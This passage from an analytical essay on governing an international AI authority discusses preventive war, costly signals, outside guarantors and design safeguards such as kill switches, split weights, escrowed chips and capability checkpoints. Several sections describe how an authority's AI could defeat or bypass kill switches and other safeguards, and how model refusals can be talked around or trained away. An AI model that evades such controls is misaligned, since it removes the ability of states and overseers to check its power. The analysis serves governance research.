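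The support of many states would protect the authority only if they were prepared to fight. France built Osirak and lost a citizen in the raid, but it did not retaliate or rebuild the reactor. International approval did not protect Osirak either. The IAEA had inspected the reactor, and its director general called the raid an attack on the agency's safeguards. Members of an AI authority would have more at stake than a supplier or an inspector, because their own machines and staff would be at risk. But a member that had contributed only money might react much as France did.

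The two cases differ most in how far states could recover if they did nothing. A country whose rival gets the bomb can build its own, find an ally that has one, or rely on the rival's fear of retaliation. The bomb also gives less power over others than many people expect. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get their way.

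In the earlier example, a rival's first bomb might reduce a state's fighting value from 0.5 to 0.45, a drop just small enough to allow a peaceful bargain. An authority that achieved a decisive strategic advantage might reduce it to 0, and the state would have no later chance to catch up. American restraint in 1949 and 1964 is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because American leaders could expect to remain secure afterwards, and states facing a dominant AI authority might not.

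It would also be harder to do permanent damage to the authority than it was to Syria's nuclear programme. Iran's uranium survived in cylinders that people can carry, and model weights are far easier to copy and hide than uranium. An authority would be most tempting to attack in its first years, if it had not yet copied its work elsewhere, kept nearly all its machines in one small country, had no nuclear-armed member and had an old enemy within bombing range.

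## Why promises, costly gestures and outside guarantors may not reassure

An authority that knew it was a tempting target would try to convince other states that it was no threat to them. Governments usually do this by making public promises, spending money to show that they mean them, tying themselves to shared institutions or finding a powerful third country to guarantee the deal. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to pull far ahead in AI. By restraint they mean choosing not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make doing so easy. They don't address how several countries could make commitments jointly, which they leave to later research, so their argument needs some adjusting for an international authority.

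### Why today's assurances may not outlast the power shift

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. One is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once the country is far more powerful. In the earlier example, suppose the authority gives the states half the stake and promises to keep doing so once it is dominant. If it broke the promise, it would gain the states' half in every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth 5, so a penalty of 6 would deter it. But if AI had made the stake ten times larger by then, breaking the promise would be worth 50, and a penalty of 6 would do little to deter it.

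The other obstacle is that the people in charge may change or come to want more. Governments lose elections, and leaders who never thought of dominating anyone may start to when they find that they can. The standard models of signalling leave this out because they assume that a government's intentions stay the same. In Patell and Guest's model, a state attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than c/V, where c is what the state would lose in a war and V is what it would lose if the leading country crushed it. If V is twenty times c, the state attacks when the chance is above 5 percent.

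Their model allows the authority's intentions to change once, but a dominant authority might have dozens of successive boards. Suppose today's board is certain to keep its word and gives the states the whole stake now. From the next period, the authority is dominant and gives them half. In each period after that, there is some chance that a new board takes everything. The states stay peaceful only if that chance is below about 1.4 percent per period. If the periods are years, a 1.4 percent chance in each adds up to roughly a one in four chance of betrayal within twenty years.

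An international body might do better here than a single country. MacAskill and Hadshar's example gave any one leader a 20 percent chance of wanting an autocracy. If new leaders arrive every period and one of them can act alone, the risk is 20 percent per period. If two must agree, the risk falls to 4 percent, which is still too high. If three must agree, it falls to 0.8 percent, which the states could accept. As in their example, this works only if the leaders are independent and each has a real say. This arrangement also reassures members more than outsiders, because the board might easily agree to crush an outsider such as China even if it would never agree to crush one of its own members.

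### Four kinds of costly signal

A government sacrifices nothing by stating good intentions, so an aggressive one will do it as readily as a restrained one. Signals that involve some sacrifice might be more convincing, and Patell and Guest consider four kinds. The examples here are adapted to an AI authority.

| Kind of cost | When the authority pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise, with sanctions for breaking it |
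| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | A large gift to poorer countries |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments to outsiders |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party |

Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, the leading country is either restrained or aggressive, and others must decide whether to attack without knowing which. If the penalty is large enough, both kinds of country make the promise and keep it, so the others can be reassured without ever learning which kind they face.

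It is hard to see who would impose such a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained by it. Other governments could refuse to cooperate afterwards, but a dominant country might not need them. Research on ordinary disputes between countries finds signs that leaders are penalized for breaking their word. There is less evidence that the penalty is usually severe enough to make them keep it, according to *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026).

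In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and the Western sanctions that followed did not stop it from invading on a much larger scale in 2022.

An AI authority might have even less to lose by breaking a promise. It would have no voters and, at first, no reputation. Its members could cut off its funding, but only while it still needed it. And if the authority broke a promise to an outsider and the members shared the gains, they might not want to punish it.

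Formal rules on the use of force would help a little. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a stronger say before the United States attacks anyone, but they show how easily such a rule could be worded too narrowly. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week. An attack using advanced AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. An authority's charter would have the same gap if it required a vote before military action but did not cover shutting down a country's power grid.

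### Why an aggressive authority would copy a restrained one

Sunk costs fail to reassure for a different reason: someone with bad intentions would incur them too. Suppose Tom, who will soon control the lease on the flat he shares with Anna, takes her on an expensive holiday to show how much he values her company. If he planned to evict her, he would still pay for the holiday, because he would lose the flat if she gave notice now. He might even pay for a better holiday, since he would expect to have the whole flat to himself.

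In Patell and Guest's model, other countries can't tell from a gift whether the leading side is restrained or aggressive. Suppose war would leave the leading side worse off by 1, and an aggressive leader expects to gain 10 from dominance. A restrained leader would give away as much as 1 to avoid the war, and an aggressive one as much as 11. The aggressive leader would therefore make any gift that the restrained one is willing to make.

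Costly gestures are better evidence of resolve than of restraint. In 2022 NATO put about 40,000 troops under its command in eastern Europe, which its secretary general described as a message to Moscow. The expense is some evidence of resolve, because a government that would not fight for the region has less reason to pay for troops there. But a government that is hiding something has the most to gain from looking honest, so it has more reason to make a costly gesture of restraint.

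Sawada and colleagues propose that a state can improve its threats by committing to a rule for which signals it will send, perhaps in law or in an automated system, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. The founders of an AI authority would be in a similar position, because they would not know who would eventually run it. They could set up a system that automatically warns members if a later board tries to change the authority's aims. But the warning would be useful only if that board could not switch it off and members could still act on it.

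Installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs. If the authority owes the payments no matter how it behaves, an aggressive board will agree to them as readily as a restrained one. The authority could also stop paying once nobody could force it to continue.

Reducible costs are more promising because whoever pays them gets the money back by behaving well. Tom could leave a large deposit with a friend, who would return it only if Anna was still living in the flat a year later. This would cost an honest Tom very little. To deter a dishonest Tom, the deposit would have to be worth more to him than having the flat to himself, and the friend would have to be able to keep it from him. An AI authority would need someone who could hold a huge deposit in escrow and keep it from the most powerful body in the world.

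### How doubt makes reassurance easier

None of these measures is likely to satisfy a state that is sure the authority will become dominant and then crush it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful because they think few governments will be that sure. A government may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the leading country is about to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy others. Reassurance then only has to bring the overall risk below the level at which war becomes worthwhile.

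In the example where the authority might become dominant in any period, that level was 11 percent per period. Suppose the states think there is a 50 percent chance that dominance is possible. If it is, they give the authority a 40 percent chance of reaching it by the next period, and an 80 percent chance of then taking everything. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16 percent, so they attack. Now suppose that regular diplomacy, the appointment of people with a record of restraint and a few binding rules reduce the 80 percent to 50. The risk falls to 10 percent and the states stay peaceful, even though they still think a dominant authority would be as likely as not to betray them. (This assumes that a restrained authority would leave them as well off as they are now.)

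Efforts to reassure can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming. If the authority's rules had this effect and raised the 40 percent in the example to 70, the risk would be 17.5 percent, higher than before anyone tried to reassure the states.

Doubts about whether dominance is possible and imminent help to keep the peace, but they may fade as AI improves. States with no such doubts would have to be at least 89 percent confident of the authority's restraint to choose peace. Patell and Guest point out that the advantage might be temporary, so restraint might have to last only until other countries caught up. This would reassure America's rivals more than states facing a monopoly authority, because the authority's job would be to prevent anyone from catching up.

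### Whether institutions can bind a dominant power

Very strong states have reassured weaker ones before. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars, when the winner suddenly had far more power than anyone else. The winner could dominate the other states, withdraw, or build an order that they would willingly join. To build such an order, it had to convince weaker states that it would neither dominate nor abandon them, and since 1815 winners have increasingly done this through institutions. After 1945, for example, the United States helped found the United Nations, NATO and the institutions that oversee international finance.

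In Ikenberry's account, these institutions "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses one dispute does not lose everything. The balance between free and slave states in the Senate once reassured American slaveholders in a similar way. Democracies are better at binding themselves, partly because foreigners can see how they make decisions and can argue their own case to them. Ikenberry's best evidence is that the Western order outlived the Soviet threat. When the Cold War ended, America's allies could have banded together against the one remaining superpower, but they showed little sign of doing so.

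A dominant AI authority would have much less reason to bind itself than the leading state Ikenberry describes. That state accepts limits because it expects its lead to shrink and wants rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. An authority that expected to stay ahead forever would not need such rules. The United States also needed its allies' soldiers, bases and markets during the Cold War, whereas a project that had automated 99 percent of the economy, as MacAskill and Hadshar imagine, might not need anyone else's help.

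Some scholars doubt that institutions did much to restrain even the United States. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that they effectively limit a dominant state's power. Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, accepts that an existing order can constrain its members for a while, because a new one is hard to build, but thinks a powerful enough state may be able to revise it in the long term. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation, although its allies France and Germany objected.

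In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002), Nau quotes Schweller's view that an institution cannot be both independent of strong states and able to bind them. Schweller attributes the peace among Western democracies to their shared values and America's benign intentions. An AI authority with the world's strongest AI might be the first exception to Schweller's rule, since it could be independent and still bind everyone, but then nothing would bind the authority itself. If its leading member controlled it instead, it would not protect anyone from that member.

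Jervis agrees that institutions are too weak to stop a great power once its leaders have made up their minds, but thinks institutions can influence those leaders much earlier, by creating habits and supporters and by affecting which tools are available in a crisis. He gives the example of chemical weapons, which the British, German and American armed forces neglected between the world wars. As a result, the weapons were less attractive to political leaders in the Second World War than they would have been after years of investment.

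By the same reasoning, an authority that had worked for years without weapons designers or military planners would be less likely to think of conquest and less prepared for it. Hoping for this is more realistic than expecting a treaty to stop a determined board. But habits take years to form, while an intelligence explosion might happen much faster, and very advanced AI could do the work of the missing designers and planners. Jervis also thinks the United States is powerful and insulated enough to resist much of this influence, and a dominant authority would be even more powerful and insulated.

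### What outside guarantees did in civil wars

When enemies cannot trust each other's promises, a third party can sometimes enforce them. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with only 20 percent of civil wars. She argues that this is because countries that make peace can keep their armies and go back behind their borders, while the two sides in a civil war have to disband their forces and join a single state. A side that has disarmed cannot defend itself if the other cheats, so the two sides often go on fighting even after they agree on how to share power.

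Walter examined 41 civil wars. She counted a settlement as successful only if both sides had bargained over it, the opposition survived as a political force and the peace lasted at least five years. An outside guarantee could range from a leader's public promise of intervention to a force of more than 10,000 soldiers.

| | Successful settlement | Decisive victory for one side |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
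| Without one | 2 | 33 |

This comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because in many of the 33 wars the two sides never held serious talks, so there was nothing to guarantee. Walter therefore also looked at only the 17 wars with negotiations. All six with a guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the other eleven. In this smaller group, a war's length and deadliness no longer affected the chance of a settlement, but a military stalemate still increased it.

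In the war in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the guerrillas were the weaker side. They signed a peace agreement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, who would stay until a new government was in place. Two years earlier, Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrillas' leaders, had said he would rather control the army and leave every seat in parliament to the white leader, Ian Smith, than have a majority in parliament while Smith controlled the army. Members of an AI authority might similarly care more about who held the model weights than about their seats on its board.

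Six out of six is a striking result, but the sample is small and some of the cases are debatable. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement, which Syrian troops enforced, as a success, but historians usually date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990. An African peacekeeping force promised to Chad in 1979 did not arrive on schedule and the settlement collapsed, but Walter counts Chad as a war without a guarantee. Leaving out guarantees that failed would make the success rate look better than it should.

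*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* (Peceny and Stanley, 2001) questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary. El Salvador's civil war ended in 1992 with UN observers but no outside army to enforce the peace, and it has not resumed. Walter left this case out because five years had not yet passed since the war ended.

Even in Walter's own cases, a weak outside guarantee could be enough if the agreement gave each side other protection. In Sudan in 1972, the southern rebels' outside guarantee was little more than the personal word of the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, but they also got their own regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. Two years later, Ethiopian officers overthrew Haile Selassie. In 1983, Sudan's president abolished the regional government, and civil war broke out again.

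### Who could guarantee states against the authority

States that joined an AI authority would be somewhere between countries making peace and rebels laying down their arms. They would keep their armies but give up the independent AI programmes that those armies might need to stay useful. Walter lists three things that make a guarantor believable: an interest of its own in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side breaks the deal, and some visible sign that it will act, such as troops already in place.

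Several great powers could meet these conditions before the authority became dominant, but none could match its force afterwards. A second project with equally strong AI could guarantee the deal, but then the authority would have no monopoly, and the two might race each other or join forces against everyone else.

The most plausible guarantor is a nuclear-armed outsider. If Fearon is right that deterrence would survive, this outsider could threaten to retaliate on behalf of a weaker country. But few would believe that it would risk its own cities for another country unless it expected to be the authority's next target. A group of states could offer a guarantee together, but Walter thinks group guarantees are less convincing because any member's hesitation makes the whole group look irresolute.

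The guarantor would also have to stay much longer than in a civil war, where the most dangerous period is the transition and outside troops can usually leave once the country has a new government and army. States facing a dominant authority would be vulnerable for as long as it existed. A guarantor strong enough to protect them for that long might come to dominate them itself. Syria, for example, sent its army into Lebanon in 1976 and kept troops there until 2005.

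Two of the settlements Walter studied, in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, lasted without a guarantor. In both cases, neither side had an organised army, so neither could launch a surprise attack. Walter also found that enemies felt safer when each kept some weapons the other could see than when both had to disarm. For an AI authority, this suggests leaving members with some power of their own and giving the board as little as possible that it could use against them.

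## Design features that protect states after the authority becomes dominant

The designers of an AI authority could limit what it can do, so that states need not rely on its promises. A design feature makes preventive war less likely only if it slows the fall in states' fighting value (w) or guarantees them something after the authority becomes dominant. A slower fall gives the authority time to compensate them, and a guarantee leaves them with less to lose.

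If power shifts suddenly, the guarantee must be large enough to meet the earlier condition for nuclear-armed states. Peace requires w(now) ≤ (1 − δ) + δf, where f is the guaranteed floor. With a fighting value, w(now), of 0.5 and a discount factor, δ, of 0.9, the floor must be at least (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.44. If war were more damaging and the fighting value only 0.2, a floor of about 0.11 would be enough. The floor can be lower still if power shifts over several periods and the authority hands over the current stake in the meantime.

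| Periods the fall takes | Floor needed if w starts at 0.5 | Floor needed if w starts at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.31 | None |
| 5 | 0.15 | None |
| 7 | None | None |

The guarantee also has to be dependable. Suppose a feature would secure half the stake for the states if it worked and nothing if it failed. States with a fighting value of 0.5 would have to be 89 percent sure it would work, while states with a fighting value of 0.2 would have to be only 22 percent sure.

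If several states could each attack alone, they would need a higher combined floor than a single state, because they would have to share the first period's stake. Three states, each with a fighting value of 0.2, would each need a floor of about 0.19, or 0.56 in total.

### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill sets out a detailed design for a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a draft treaty in plain English. He only tentatively supports such a project and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chipmaking.

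The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing with the project, whether or not they joined it. Other governments and large companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

Members would need the project's permission to train any AI model with more than 10^27 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that to train, so the limit would have to be lower to cover them. The treaty would let the project change the limit as algorithms improved and people learned more about what AI can do.

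With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. These decisions include setting limits on the AI's goals, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block any action against itself, much as it can in the Security Council.

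The draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders to agree. If only the shares held by member governments counted towards the two-thirds needed for major decisions, the United States could therefore make those decisions alone until other governments had bought at least 11 percent of the project.

The physical safeguards would protect the other founders better than their votes would. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

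Suppose the United States seized the data centres on its soil after the project had built AGI. It would have half the chips, but it would need five other founders to decrypt the weights. The other eight founders could decrypt them without American help and run the AI on their half of the chips. They would therefore still have the means to fight back, provided that the United States had no complete copy of the weights.

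That condition is difficult to meet, because a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machine may be able to copy the model at that moment. The draft treaty spreads the computing power among the founders but omits the kill switches and the split weights, the two features that the other founders would need most.

### Terms that expire after power has shifted

The treaty would be temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill took this idea from the original Intelsat.

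Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at the start and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In return, the United States promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it.

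The United States kept its promise, but it was not dominant in the way an AI authority might be. It had wanted a shared system partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and other governments had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. Five years after AGI, the country running the project might not need anyone's cooperation. The other founders would then have little left to bargain with when they asked for better terms.

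A sunset clause, which ends an organisation's powers on a set date unless its members renew them, helps only if that date comes while members can still shut the organisation down. For an AI authority, requiring renewal before each large step in capability would be safer than waiting until some years after AGI. The authority would still have a reason to hurry if it expected to lose the vote.

### What the plan offers China

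| Feature | The other eight founders | China, if it stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rules | They can block the United States, and it can block them | No vote |
| Spread of data centres | They keep half the computing power | No control over any of it |
| Kill switches | Strong protection while the switches work | None, unless a founder acts for China |
| Split weights | Strong protection if nobody has a full copy | None, and the weights are harder to steal |
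| Permanent terms after AGI | Little, because they come too late | None |
| Equity | 15 percent between them | Less than 1 percent |
| Pledge to respect sovereignty | A promise, backed by the other safeguards | A promise only |

MacAskill would like China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. China could buy shares and votes from the 23 percent that is for sale. But he presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China would have no kill switch and no part of the weights.

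If China stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models, it would count as a country in good standing. It would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate China's sovereignty. Countries that lost good standing would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade.

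China would get a little under 1 percent of the equity. Half of the reserved 10 percent would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population, and China has about a sixth of the world's people. Even if the project came to own everything at stake, that share would be far below the 11 percent that a state with a fighting value of 0.2 needs. The project's members could also take the benefits away, because they would decide whether China was still in good standing.

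To qualify for these protections, China would have to give up the AI programme that might have protected it. Its nuclear weapons would probably protect it better than the treaty would. The other founders might offer some reassurance. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that even a group without China could reassure it if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. But all eight are friends of the United States, and they may not press a switch to save its rival.

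The threats that MacAskill thinks might persuade the United States to share control include strikes on its data centres, and even war, if it tried to build AGI alone. His plan would give the other founders a reason to drop such threats, but would give China much less reason to do so.

### Making abuse impossible instead of forbidding it

A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes a later abuse of power impossible or very hard, whereas a promise would only forbid it. Patell and Guest consider several ways the United States might give such a guarantee, and some automatic penalties with a similar purpose. Most of their ideas would also suit an international authority.

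The authority could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons or crippling another country's computers. But these abilities may come with general intelligence, in which case developers would have to find and remove them. Alternatively, the AI could have the abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, whoever gave the order. Today's models are not reliable enough for this. Users can often talk them out of a refusal, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away with little compute.

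An AI that refused to attack anyone could still invent things that people might use to attack. An authority could ask it for cheap robots and better batteries, then build an army from them. Banning every invention with a military use would rule out much of the science that people want from AI.

AI also helps build its successors, so Patell and Guest suggest that each system might agree to work only on successors that carry the same guarantee. This would protect states for much longer, but people might then be unable to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make bad rules permanent.

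A simpler measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that describes how a developer wants its AI to behave. The authority could do this today, and the text could refer to the UN Charter. Under MacAskill's treaty, setting limits on this document would be a major decision. One suggested limit would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Requiring six founders to approve every change would make the members safer, but six founders might still agree to remove the rule that protected outsiders.

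Hardware could enforce some limits more firmly than a document could. Chips might contain tamper-resistant parts that block forbidden programs. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too long if AI progress is fast. The technology would also not solve the problem of research that looks harmless but has military uses.

The authority could put some of its chips in escrow, which means leaving them with a third party who can keep or destroy them if it breaks its word. It could still use the chips remotely, so it would never need them back. Money would have to be returned before the authority could use it, and the authority could behave well until then and attack the next day. Chips might also keep their value better than cash.

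An authority strong enough to attack a country might also be able to seize that country's chips from the escrow holder. But the holder could destroy them as soon as it learned of the attack, so the authority would have to overpower both countries at once. If a coalition of democracies founded the authority, a convincing holder might be India or even China, but the founders would then worry that the holder would steal the AI running on those chips.

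Patell and Guest also take from the engineer Eric Drexler the idea of building weapons that work only in defence. An "active shield" would fire only after detecting an attack. The authority might try to fake an attack to trigger its own shield, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. A missile that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. Neither weapon would reassure anyone if the authority also had plenty of ordinary weapons.

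Lastly, a mechanism could automatically take away something the authority values if it attacks, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar mechanism. If one party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A machine that cut the power would not need other states to recognise its decision, but it might respond to a false alarm, and an enemy would have good reason to create one.

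| Mechanism | What other states would have to verify | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that cannot or will not attack | Every known system has the limit, and there are no secret systems | Reliable control over AI behaviour, and ways to inspect it |
| Sovereignty rules in the specification | The AI in use follows the published text | Reliable training methods |
| Limits in hardware | Nobody has altered the chips or built unrestricted ones | The hardware itself |
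| Chips in escrow | The chips abroad are a large part of the total | A way to stop the holder from copying the AI |
| Defensive weapons | Most of the arsenal has the limits, and nobody can remove them | Sensors that neither side can fool |
| Automatic penalties | The trigger works and covers the important assets | Attack detection that nobody can fake |

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. The founders of an international authority might accept them more readily, because they would be limiting a new body that they did not yet trust.

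Imperfect safeguards may be enough if war is already unattractive. Suppose three safeguards each have a 40 percent chance of holding, and any one that holds would secure half the stake for the states. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 78 percent. That is well above the 22 percent needed by states with a fighting value of 0.2, but below the 89 percent needed by states with a fighting value of 0.5. The failures might not be independent, however, because an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard could probably defeat others.

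### Slower growth and shared capability

The authority could also grow more slowly. Its monopoly would make this easier, because it could pause with less risk of losing its lead to a rival than a company faces today. MacAskill thinks being able to stop for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

His own plan, though, begins with a sprint. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in order to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses later. Outsiders would find the sprint the most alarming part, because they would lose ground fastest then and would have only the project's word that it would slow down.

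With formal checkpoints, states would rely less on trusting the authority to control the pace of AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such checkpoints for a project run by the US government. Staff would report to the leadership whenever the project's effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a set amount. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to refuse permission for a new model, and both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

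In an international authority, member governments could share that power with the experts. They would then judge a model's effect on the balance of power as well as its safety. In the example with no guaranteed floor, they would have to spread the fall in their fighting value over at least seven periods. New abilities sometimes surprise even developers, so the governments could misjudge a step, and a cautious board would keep each step well below the limit.

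Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage without violence, while letting its adversaries keep their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy ahead of winning.

States would lose less power if they held some of the capability. Members of MacAskill's project could buy advanced chips. Some spread of technology might be good because it would make power less concentrated, according to author comments in an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat gave its members all the technical information about its satellites. An AI project could be more selective, for instance by giving founders only encrypted pieces of the weights.

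A group of states could go further and build its own AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could help its members preserve their sovereignty and gain more influence over how the world governs AI. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. If the partnership's members also belonged to an AI authority, their own project would give them a backup, but it would end the authority's monopoly.

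Advanced AI is more likely to leak when more parties hold it. If nine governments each had a complete copy of the weights and a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be 17 percent per year. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI with strong hacking and virology skills would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Splitting the weights avoids much of this danger, because a thief would have to steal from six governments. But a government with one piece of a model cannot run it alone, so it gains a veto but no independent strength.

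### When a kill switch makes attack more likely

A kill switch can prevent an attack or provoke one, depending on how long it will keep working. Suppose war would be so damaging to states that their fighting value is only 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting is worth 0.5 to them and the best peace is worth 1. They would let the authority become dominant because fighting to stop it would leave them worse off.

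Suppose the states also have a switch that turns off the authority's data centres without a war, and that this raises their fighting value to 0.5. If the switch will always work, the authority must keep offering them half the stake, so they have no need to use it. If the authority will be able to bypass the switch next period, using it now is worth 5 and waiting is worth only 1. States that would never have bombed the authority will therefore turn it off while they can.

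As with the risk of sudden dominance, states would act if they thought the switch had more than an 11 percent chance of failing per period. A more powerful switch has to be more durable, because this limit falls as the switch raises the states' fighting value. If it raised that value to 0.7, the limit would be just under 5 percent.

(These figures treat a shutdown as permanent. If the authority could recover from it, using the switch would be worth less.)

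It is hard to make the switch durable, because the authority's AI would keep getting better at finding flaws in software and hardware while the switch stayed the same. The authority might also weaken the switch by accident. If engineers installed backup generators to protect a data centre from storms, the generators would also keep it running after a switch cut off the mains. A switch in one building would be useless once the authority had a copy of its AI in another.

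Members could test the switches, for example by turning off a data centre for an hour without warning. If a test failed, they would at least know that they had lost their protection, perhaps in time to use another switch. Alternatively, the chips could be designed to stop working each month unless enough members renewed their permission. To run the chips without permission, the authority would have to defeat the lock on many of them, which should take longer and be easier to notice than blocking one shutdown signal.

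The best arrangement would have several safeguards that fail at different times, with no single failure large enough to cause panic. Members could add new safeguards as old ones weakened. This would work as long as they replaced safeguards faster than the AI learned to defeat them, and nobody knows whether they could do that against a superintelligence.

### Protecting the authority without frightening everyone else

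Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A country can protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for leaving the project alone. He has the United States and China in mind, but an authority would face the same choices.

Protection includes air defences, hidden or scattered sites, stronger buildings and spare equipment. Most of the money is spent before any attack, and an attacker can still look for an unprotected weak point. Mueller also counts strikes on an enemy's weapons as protection, but an authority that carried them out would confirm outsiders' fears.

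Threats of retaliation may be cheaper if the authority's members already have strong armed forces. They are believable against a missile attack but less so against sabotage, because the members may not know whom to punish or may not think the damage is worth a war. Mueller notes that a country could make escalation look more likely by placing its data centres near civilians. It would be cruel for an international body to protect itself this way.

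Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well. Access to the authority's AI would be this kind of reward, but outsiders would also need to trust the authority to keep its side of the bargain. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, and that rivals who already suspect a country will notice whatever confirms their suspicion.

A project cannot protect itself as much as possible and also reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable. This conflict is worse for an authority with a monopoly than for the United States. If the United States and China both make their data centres harder to destroy, each still has its own AI, but outsiders may lose their only means of stopping the authority if it protects its data centres in the same way.

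The Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller propose for the United States relies heavily on protection. It aims to bring the country safely through the arrival of AGI, whatever course that takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and try to keep its long-term options open.

An authority that copied the strategy would be harder to attack but also more frightening. If it made its sites secure enough to cut the states' fighting value from 0.5 to 0.2, the floor they need would fall from 0.44 to 0.11. With no floor, they would still attack, because fighting would be worth 2 and the best peace only 1. Security alone would keep the peace only if it cut their fighting value to 0.1 or less.

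It would be safer to build defences at the start, when the authority has nothing worth attacking. If construction began later, states that saw it would have a reason to attack before it was finished.

States could use the Rideout strategy themselves by protecting their power grids, computer networks and nuclear forces against whatever the authority might do. This would improve their worst-case outcome without weakening the authority. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes the related argument that each side in the Cold War was safe because it could retaliate after an attack, not because it constantly threatened to strike first. The essay recommends that countries keep many ways to retaliate, and that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

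The essay also recommends that the United States keep up with its rivals in AI, which a monopoly authority would prevent other states from doing. It treats sudden shifts in power as a minor concern because it predicts that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. It was published in February 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer, so states might now have less time to prepare than it assumes.

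Deliberately leaving the authority vulnerable could also reassure states. Mueller points out that this works only if rivals believe they could do enough damage to deter bad behaviour. This vulnerability would be hard to arrange for the United States, where private companies own many sites, but easier for an authority with a few data centres. The authority could defend those sites against missiles and still let its members switch them off together. But non-members would remain afraid unless some of them also had access to a switch.

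### Who should be able to stop the authority

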